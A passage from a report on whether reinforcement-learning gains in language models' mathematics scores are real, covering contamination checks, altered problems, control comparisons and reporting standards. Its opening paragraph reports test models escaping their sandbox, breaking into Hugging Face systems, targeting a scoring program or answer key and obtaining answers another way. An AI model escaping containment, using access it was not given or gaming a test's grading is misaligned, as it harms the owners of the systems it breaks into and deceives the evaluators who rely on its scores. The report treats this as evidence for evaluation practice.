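Isolation itself can fail. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their restricted environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Angulo and colleagues report that accounts differ on whether the break-in reached an answer key. OpenAI first said that it did, but independent investigators concluded that the models had been targeting the scoring program. Both accounts agree that the models obtained answers another way during the same runs. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its safety settings for the test, so the case is weak evidence of how often this happens. The investigators also found that the transcripts had been altered, so evaluators need to monitor the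 environment's boundary separately.

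## Do the gains hold on new and altered problems?

A gain that comes from remembered answers should disappear on problems whose answers the model could not have seen. To get such problems, researchers wait for new ones (such as next year's contest paper), write a program that generates them, or alter known problems so that the published answers are no longer correct.

A problem can be altered by changing its numbers or its premise. For example, a problem might ask how many positive divisors 12 has. Since 12 = 2² × 3¹, the standard rule adds one to each exponent and multiplies the results, which gives (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 6. If the number changes to 72 = 2³ × 3², the same method gives 4 × 3 = 12. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues changed the premise instead. They told models to suppose that the rule adds the results, which makes the correct answer for 12 equal to 3 + 2 = 5.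 A model that has memorized only the original answer will answer 6 every time. Being able to apply the standard method is enough to solve the problem with a new number, but with the changed premise the model also has to use the new rule in place of the standard one.

### Contests held after training

AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT are clean tests for any model released before the contests took place. In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested three older Qwen models on both contests, before and after reinforcement learning. They trained the models with DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two variants of GRPO, and with their own method, Seirênes, in which the model also writes misleading hints and learns to solve problems despite them. The table gives starting scores in percent and gains in points, averaged over 32 responses per problem.

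| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, start | 10.2 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Gain from DAPO | 3.9 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Gain from Seirênes | 12.6 | 9.9 | 12.5 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, start | 61.5 | 48.8 | 56.8 | 31.9 |
| Gain from DAPO | 1.5 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| Gain from Dr. GRPO | 3.5 | 14.5 | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| Gain from Seirênes | 12.8 | 16.1 | 14.0 | 7.5 |
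| Qwen3-30B-A3B, start | 75.0 | 60.6 | 75.1 | 41.0 |
| Gain from DAPO | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Gain from Seirênes | 6.8 | 13.5 | 4.6 | 8.0 |

Across the seven trained models, the average gain was 7.0 points on AIME 2026 and 6.4 on AIME 2024. If better recall of old problems had produced most of the improvement, the 2024 gain should have been much larger. DAPO added only 0.1 points to the largest model's score on AIME 2026, but one result on 30 problems could easily be chance. The gains on AIME 2025 are the largest, but the team tracked accuracy on that contest during training and may have made choices that suited it.

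Testing on new problems prevents models from recalling answers, but it does not correct other errors in a measured gain. Zhang and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 1.0. If the starting models do better at a lower temperature and the trained models do not, the measured gains are overstated on both old and new contests.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gain in a weaker model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from the MATH training set. Its average on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME exams rose from 7.7% to 14.3%, and single-response accuracy improved on each of the three. But with 32 responses per problem, the starting model scored higher on AIME 2026, with 36.7% against 30.0%, a difference of two problems. This is another instance of the pass@k pattern. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained far less from the same training, rising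 from 2.8% to 3.5%.

Yin and colleagues also checked whether formatting explained the Qwen model's 8.2-point gain on MATH-500. Correctly reasoned but misformatted answers fell only from 1.8% to 0.6% of the total, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. The "reasoning errors" include endless repetition and responses that only restate the problem, so the 7-point fall may overstate the improvement in mathematics. Much of the AIME gain also did not depend on a verifier. A version trained on ordinary chat requests, with a reward model that never saw a reference answer, averaged 11.7% on the three AIME exams, a gain of 4.0 points compared with 6.6 with verifiable rewards.

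The broadest comparison is in *What Outcome RL Buys*, which tested 20 released RL models and their starting models on 276 problems from MathArena, a platform that evaluates models on recent mathematics contests. Of these problems, 213 date from 2025, and the other 63 date from February 2026, after all the models had been released. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that MathArena has reported signs of contamination in AIME 2024. MathArena's software also asks a model to restate a badly formatted answer, so format learning counts for less (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026).

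All 20 trained models scored higher than their starting models, by 8.1 points on average. The smallest gain, 0.2 points, is not very informative, because both models in that pair were limited to about 4,000 tokens and finished at most 6% of their responses. The largest, 17.1 points, came from a model that had learned to finish within its limit of 8,000 tokens. It completed 89% of its responses, while its starting model completed only 20%. A longer limit would shrink that gain, even on new problems. But nine of the starting models already finished at least 90% of their responses, and in all nine cases the trained model's finished responses were correct more often than the starting model's.

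The paper also used the contest dates to check for contamination. It looked at problems that the trained model sometimes solved but the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, having finished each one. If the starting model had memorised the 2025 problems, it would fail fewer of them, and training would seem to add more on the 2026 problems. None of the 20 pairs showed this pattern. If the 2025 problems had leaked into the RL data, training would seem to add more on those. Two models, STILL-3 and Skywork-OR1-7B, showed a clear difference in that direction, but they had only 11 and 13 such problems from 2026, too few to rule out chance. The check is also narrow, because problems of this kind contributed at most 2.1 points to any model's gain.

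Nearly all of these models had trained on mathematics with little or no physics, yet they also improved in physics, by an average of 4.6 points on a set of 300 problems and 3.3 points on a harder set of 671. Leaked contest mathematics can't explain these gains, although part of them again comes from the models finishing in time.

The evidence from code is weaker. In the study by Yin and colleagues, training on mathematics raised the HumanEval score from 58.5% to 82.9%, with almost no programming in the training set. But HumanEval was released in 2021, long before the model, and the score is very sensitive to format. A model trained for one pass through the data scored 7.3%, and one trained for five passes scored 81.1%. Yin and colleagues attribute most of the early variation to how quickly each model learned the response format.

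### Generated problems and changed numbers

Some of the largest gains free of contamination come from program-generated problems. For example, Egashira and colleagues measured gains of 65 and 77 points on new sums of decimal numbers after training with a perfect verifier. No dataset could have contained most of those sums, but the models had practised thousands of similar ones. The result therefore shows that RLVR can build a narrow skill, but it is only weak evidence of improvement in mathematics in general. The RandomCalculation experiment has the same limit.

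Altered contest problems are closer to what the usual tests measure. MATH-Perturb changes problems from the MATH dataset in two ways. In the simple version, details change but the original method still works, while the hard version requires a different method. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 93.9% on the simple version and 73.9% on the hard one. After training with Seirênes, it scored 97.4% and 79.1%, so the gain persisted on both. Training with Scaf-GRPO, which gives the model hints from reference solutions, left the simple score unchanged and lowered the hard one to 71.7%. Zhang and colleagues did not report MATH-Perturb scores for DAPO, so we can't tell how ordinary RLVR would have done.

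Seirênes also reduced the average fall in accuracy when questions contain irrelevant or misleading text, from 10.5 points to 8.1 over three tests. The model was trained to resist misleading hints, so the tests partly measure a skill it was trained on. On one of the three, a set of school-level word problems with irrelevant sentences added, it did no better than its starting model.

### Changed premises

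Chen and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the rule behind each MATH problem, invent a contrary one, and rewrite the problem and its solution to match. The RL-trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones, and the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. One altered problem put addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, but the model followed the usual order and got 1 instead of 3.

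Chen and colleagues conclude that the models recite knowledge rather than reason. The models often failed to follow an unfamiliar rule, but the paper doesn't report the starting models' scores on the altered problems, so the results don't show that RLVR caused the failures. Training would have helped if the 7-billion-parameter starting model had scored 35%, and done harm if it had scored 45%.

The altered problems may also measure something other than reasoning. One of them defines average speed as time divided by distance. A model might correct this as if it were a mistake, which many users would want. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. Flaws at that rate could account for only a small part of a 34-point drop, but the students' criteria did not include whether Gemini's new answer was correct.

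### Problems unlike the training set

Chen and colleagues did compare trained and untrained models in their distribution-shift test. They used an embedding model to sort about 45,000 problems into clusters by meaning, and trained on the 2,000 problems nearest the centre of one cluster. They then sorted the remaining problems into five groups by distance from the training set and tested the models on 80 from each. The table shows the gain over the starting model, in points.

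| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.25 | 6.50 | 5.00 | 1.25 | −2.50 |

The final losses are only two or three problems each, so they are weak evidence that training did harm. The steady decline is more convincing, because five unrelated numbers would decline steadily only once in 120 times. Both models show this pattern, although they were tested on the same problems. However, the training set was deliberately narrow, and ordinary RLVR datasets are much broader. The problems were also public, so the experiment measures how far a gain transfers, not whether it depends on recall.

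In another test, the team trained each model on problems of a single difficulty level, from 1 to 5, and tested it on an equal number of problems from every level. Training the smaller model on either of the two hardest levels raised its average accuracy from 69.0% to 78.5%, while training it on either of the two easiest raised it to 72.0%. On the hardest test problems, its accuracy rose from 22.5% to 47.5% after training on the hard levels and to 32.5% or 35.0% after training on the easy ones. The larger model started at an average of 79.0% and improved by at most 2.5 points. But Chen and colleagues chose each checkpoint by its score on this same test, which inflates all the gains and could by itself explain the larger model's. This bias has less effect on the advantage of hard training problems, because every trained version was selected the same way.

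### Is the new version simply harder?

A model may score lower on a new or altered test because it had memorised the old one, or because the new one is harder. Before its RL training in the *Seirênes* experiments, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 75.0% on AIME 2024, 60.6% on AIME 2025 and 75.1% on AIME 2026, which it could not have seen. AIME 2025 was probably harder for the model, unless AIME 2026 was easy enough to offset the loss of memorised answers. Without the 2026 score, the 14-point drop from 2024 to 2025 could have been attributed to memorisation.

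To separate difficulty from memory, evaluators can give both versions to a control, meaning people or models that have seen neither. If A is the accuracy of the model under suspicion and C is the accuracy of the control, then

unexplained drop = (A_old − A_new) − (C_old − C_new)

Suppose the model falls from 60% to 40% while the control falls from 55% to 45%. The added difficulty would explain ten points of the model's drop, and the other ten would have another cause, such as memorised answers.

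The control should be about as good at the task as the model being tested. A model old enough to have seen neither version is often too weak. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored about 5% on both AIME 2025 and AIME 2026, so its scores can't show whether one exam is harder for a model that solves most of the problems. People can be a better match, but each person should take only one version, assigned at random, because solving one would help with the other.

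Comparing the gain on each test, as the contest studies do, avoids part of this problem because both models take the same test. But the test's difficulty can still affect the gain. A harder test may leave more room for improvement, or it may be so hard that neither model can solve much of it.

A recently published problem may not be new, as the overlap between IMO-AnswerBench and the older Big-Math showed. Evaluators therefore need to search older collections for each problem, by meaning as well as wording.

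Rewriting and renewing tests also have drawbacks. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, cite an experiment in which the accuracy of some popular models fell by up to 13% on a private imitation of GSM8K. But they warn that rephrasing problems tends to change their difficulty and that constantly renewing tests makes it hard to track progress.

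One way to check a renewed test is to see whether it ranks models as the old one did. In *MMBench-Live*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) automatically produced 5,900 new questions to replace those in a test of image understanding, then compared six models' scores on the two versions. The correlation was 0.89 for overall scores but only 0.52 for scores on individual kinds of task. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the versions are equally hard, because it would stay at 1 if every model scored ten points lower on the new version.

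### Problems that nobody had solved

The strongest evidence that progress is real comes from problems with no known answer. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. The model could not have learned the disproof from its training data because no disproof existed yet.

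This rules out recall of the answer, but not the use of known techniques, which human mathematicians also rely on. It also doesn't show how reliable the model is. One success settles an open problem no matter how many attempts came before it, so the result is closer to pass@k than to pass@1.

It also does not show how much of the progress came from RLVR. A model's ability also depends on its pretraining, its other post-training and the computing power available while it works, and no one has published an attempt at the same problem by the same model before RLVR.

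RLVR's share of the total gain can vary a lot between models, even when researchers measure every stage. *PRISM* (2026) tested three 8-billion-parameter models as base models, after mid-training and after RL, using 200 MATH-500 problems kept out of their RL training. Granite-3.3 went from 16.9% to 75.5% and then 79.5%, so RL supplied 4 of the 63 points gained. Llama-3.1 went from 2.6% to 43.1% and then 64.6%, with RL supplying about a third of the gain. Nemotron-H fell from 66.6% to 61.6% in mid-training before RL raised it to 83.0%, so RL's gain was larger than the overall gain. RL's gains may also have depended on the mid-training before it, and the differences between stage scores can't show whether they did.

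### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

A model that can solve an open problem may still do ordinary professional work poorly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

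Epoch compared different kinds of task, so the 17-point gap is not a sign of contamination. To find contamination, evaluators have to compare seen and unseen problems of the same kind. Most benchmark problems state exactly what to do and have an answer that a program can check, while a research task also requires deciding what to try and which results matter. According to Epoch, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. A model could have all these faults and still score well on benchmark problems it had never seen. Leaked test problems might have raised one model's index score more than the other's, but the study gives no evidence of that.

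Epoch's study doesn't measure the effect of RLVR either, because it had no scores from before that training. Yin and colleagues did test models before and after training, on open-ended conversation, using an AI judge to compare each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Qwen3-4B-Base had a length-adjusted win rate of 4.3%. RLVR on mathematics raised this to 29.9%, while training on chat requests with a reward model raised it to 61.2%. The two trained models' scores on MATH-500 were less than a point apart.

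## What a controlled comparison has to report

Two recent papers list what readers need to know to judge a reported gain. Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for RLVR claims, and Gupta and Joshi include a reporting protocol in their October 2026 survey of verifier errors.

### Two protocols compared

| Item | Tu and colleagues | Gupta and Joshi |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling budget | Same for both models, with a curve of accuracy against k | Pass@k alongside pass@1 |
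| Variation | At least three seeds, with a spread or interval | Seeds or variance, no minimum |
| Refusals and calibration | Unattempted questions, accuracy on shared items, calibration error | None |
| AI judges | Same responses scored under several judge prompts | Attempts to fool the judge |
| Verifier errors | None | Both error rates, at the start and end of training |
| Training reward | None | A trusted reward reported beside it |
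| Contamination | Text matching where possible, partial-prompt probes, one clean test | Tests newer than the model, one contamination probe |
| Placebo runs | None | Random and format rewards |
| Models | None | More than one family |
| Checkpoints | None | Both the final and the best |
| Release | Dataset versions, prompts, filtering rules | Verdicts and code |

The trusted reward in the second list comes from a stricter checker that scores the same responses without influencing training, as in the logic-puzzle experiment by Helff and colleagues.

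Tu and colleagues do not say whether their three seeds are training seeds or evaluation seeds. They probably mean evaluation seeds, because their own retest used released models and involved no training. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for small tests.

The clean-test rule is also too strict if taken literally. It requires no sign that the model can complete the test's problems, even from a long opening. But models can complete some problems with predictable endings on tests they have never seen, as Anand found with AIME 2026. A fairer rule would compare the completion rate on the test with the rate on problems known to be new. Tu and colleagues left text matching against training data out of their own audit because it needs more infrastructure and access to the data.

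Neither list requires researchers to find a good prompt for the starting model, and using the same prompt for both models does not guarantee one. Both lists also omit what a model could look up during the test and how many training runs a claim about a method needs.

### An audit of an invented paper

The paper and numbers in this example are invented. The paper reports that RLVR raised a base model's score from 50% to 70% on 500 public contest problems. Auditors with full access make five cumulative corrections, one at a time.

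They first replace the paper's prompt, which used a chat template the base model had never seen. With a better prompt, chosen on separate problems, the base model scores 58%, while the trained model stays at 70%.

The sampling budgets also differ. The 70% score comes from a majority vote over eight responses, but the starting score is an average over single responses. The trained model's average over single responses is 66%.

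Next, the auditors apply a second grader to both sets of responses and read the cases where the two graders disagree. These checks add 3 points to the starting model's score and 1 point to the trained model's.

They then train the starting model again with random rewards. It reaches 63%, so only 4 of the remaining 6 points depended on correct feedback. The originally trained model still beats the starting model by 6 points, so this result changes the explanation of the gain but not its size.

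The final test uses 300 problems written after the models' training data was collected. The starting model and the random-reward model both score 40%, and the trained model scores 44%.

| Step | Comparison score (%) | Trained model (%) | Difference (points) | Reduction if made alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 50 | 70 | 20 | |
| Better starting prompt | 58 | 70 | 12 | 8 |
| Matched budgets | 58 | 66 | 8 | 4 |
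| Both sets regraded | 61 | 67 | 6 | 6 |
| Random-reward run as the comparison | 63 | 67 | 4 | 10 |
| Clean test | 40 | 44 | 4 | 4 |

The last column shows how much each correction alone would take off the published 20-point gain. These reductions add up to 32 points, which would imply that training made the model 12 points worse.

Adding up the separately measured corrections gives the wrong total because several of them remove the same error. Regrading the published responses recovers many right answers that the starting model put where the grader didn't look. A better prompt gets the model to put most of those answers where the grader does look, so regrading recovers fewer. If the auditors fix the prompt first, the new prompt removes 8 points and regrading removes 2. If they regrade first, regrading removes 6 and the new prompt removes 4. The total is 10 either way, but each correction's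 share depends on the order.

The gain from the random-reward run overlaps with almost all the other corrections. Under the paper's original settings, the run would end at 60%, mostly because the model would learn the template and the answer format. After the other corrections, the run gains only 2 points, and that gain disappears on the clean test, which suggests that it came from recalling old answers. Subtracting 2 points for the random-reward run and another 2 for contamination would therefore count the same recall twice.

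The final 4-point gain also needs an error bar. Suppose 44% is the average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the trained model's advantage varies between problems with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error is then √(25²/300 + 1²/3) ≈ 1.6 points, and the 95% interval is about 1 to 7 points.

### What the checks cost and who can make them

Most of these corrections take little compute compared with training. Drawing 16 responses from each of two models on a 500-problem test requires 16,000 responses, or 0.3% of the number DeepSeek-AI's model generated during RLVR. Drawing 256 from each, enough for a curve up to k = 256, requires about 5%. A random-reward run of the same length, however, takes about as much compute as the original training.

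| Check, roughly from cheapest to most expensive | Work required | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regrading, paired error bars | No new responses | Published responses |
| Search for test problems in the RL data | Text search and some reading | The training data |
| Better prompt, matched budgets, clean test | Thousands of new responses | Access to both models |
| Verifier error rates | People reading responses | Responses from the start and end of training |
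| Random-reward run | One more training run | Starting weights, data and code |
| Repeated training | Several more runs | Starting weights, data and code |

An outsider can regrade published responses without the weights or the training data. *Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes a standard format for releasing these responses, after a survey of 50 code repositories for AI agents found that researchers tend to publish scores without the outputs used to compute them. The survey was not designed to estimate how common this is.

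An outsider who can query a model can run a clean test and some contamination checks. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) sort these checks by the access they require. Some use only generated text, others need token probabilities, and a search for reworded copies needs the training data. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting a negative result as "no contamination detected" by a particular method with a particular level of access, not as proof that the data was clean.

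An outsider who has only the finished model can check its score but not its gain, because measuring the gain also requires the starting model. Even the score can be hard to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how safety filters stopped some test prompts from reaching Claude Fable 5. The API returned a refusal, while Anthropic's own apps passed the prompt to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. Evaluators who counted refusals as failures were measuring something different from those who accepted the older model's answers.

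### How much researchers report

Reporting repeated training runs is still uncommon. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) checked 42 papers on credit assignment, which means working out which steps in a response deserve the reward. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning reported repeated runs, compared with nine of the 27 on agents or mixed settings. The sample was not random and covered one branch of the field, so these rates may not hold for RLVR papers in general.

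Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Some may also have used other model families, but the field clearly relies heavily on models that can complete old test problems from memory. Gupta and Joshi also note that several central results come from a single random seed.

Some papers already meet part of the two protocols. For example, *When Correct Solutions Repeat* reports full curves up to k = 256 for three training seeds, which is more than Tu and colleagues clearly require. But it uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME problems, where contamination is a particular concern.

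Conference checklists encourage error bars but don't specify which kind to report. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) includes the checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Under that checklist, authors should answer "yes" to the question on error bars if at least their main results have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, and should state what source of variation these capture. They can therefore answer "yes" even if they trained the model only once and got their error bars by sampling from it repeatedly.

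Reporting habits can change. According to *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), the share of papers in that field that regularly report standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there since. RLVR researchers may not adopt the practice as quickly, because large language models cost far more to train than graph models.

### What leading developers disclose

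*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. None adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the 2025 index also changed the criteria and added companies.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives much more detail about evaluation settings. Most scores are averages over five trials at the highest effort setting, and some have standard errors. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic measured Claude Opus 5 at 52.3%, close to the 51.8% on the public leaderboard. For tests with web search, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam, used another Claude model to look for retrieved answers, and scored confirmed cases as incorrect.

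The card also reports a possible case of contamination. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools on 49 mathematics problems drawn from papers posted in June 2026, but its training data also runs to June 2026. Anthropic had not checked for overlap and says it cannot rule out contamination. The card's summary table compares finished models, so it cannot show how much of any improvement came from RLVR.

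OpenAI's disclosures for GPT-6 Astra drew criticism in September. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card did not even give the number of questions in an internal hallucination test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that the model scored 62.7% with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the test).

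OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the surrounding software and the run. Variation of that size cannot explain a 37-point difference. If a developer tested the starting model with the weaker harness and the trained model with the stronger one, the change of harness alone could produce a larger gain than most RLVR papers report.

### Objections on cost

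Tu and colleagues accept that their standard makes evaluation more expensive, but consider this a necessary trade-off when results are used to justify deploying a model. Repeated training is much harder to afford, and few laboratories would pay for the roughly one hundred runs of each method that Verma estimates it can take to confirm a 2-point gain.

Setups that vary less between runs need far fewer runs. Verma warns that the calculation should use only the spread between independent training runs. Using fluctuations within one run, or differences between test questions, can give a misleading number. Researchers who can do only one run can limit their claim to the checkpoint they tested.

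Results without repeated runs can also be misleading. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, retracted one of its claims after training runs with more seeds. An early draft had reported no successes in 14 attempts, but the success rate ranged from 0% to 86% across five seeds. The paper estimates that, with that much variation, a single-run comparison would show a true 7.7-point improvement as a loss 33% to 44% of the time.

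Some checks on verifiers cost very little. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated procedure that cost $3.60 and repaired nine of 11 programming tasks with exploitable tests.

### Objections on confidentiality

Keeping a test private protects it from leaking into training data, but prevents outsiders from checking the problems and the grading. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest combining a fixed set of problems, for comparison over time, with a hidden set that maintainers regularly replace. Maintainers can publish the hidden problems after retiring them, but once published, those problems will soon be useless as a clean test.

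Developers also have commercial and legal reasons to keep training data secret. IBM scored 95 in the transparency index, so a company can disclose far more than most do. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies are generally more open, so its example does not show that its rivals could disclose as much without much commercial or legal harm.

Developers could report many of the missing facts without revealing much about their data. A developer could publish the share of each test found in its training data, and the rule it used to find matches, without releasing any training text. It could also publish the model's score from just before RLVR, measured under the same settings as the final score, without releasing the earlier model.
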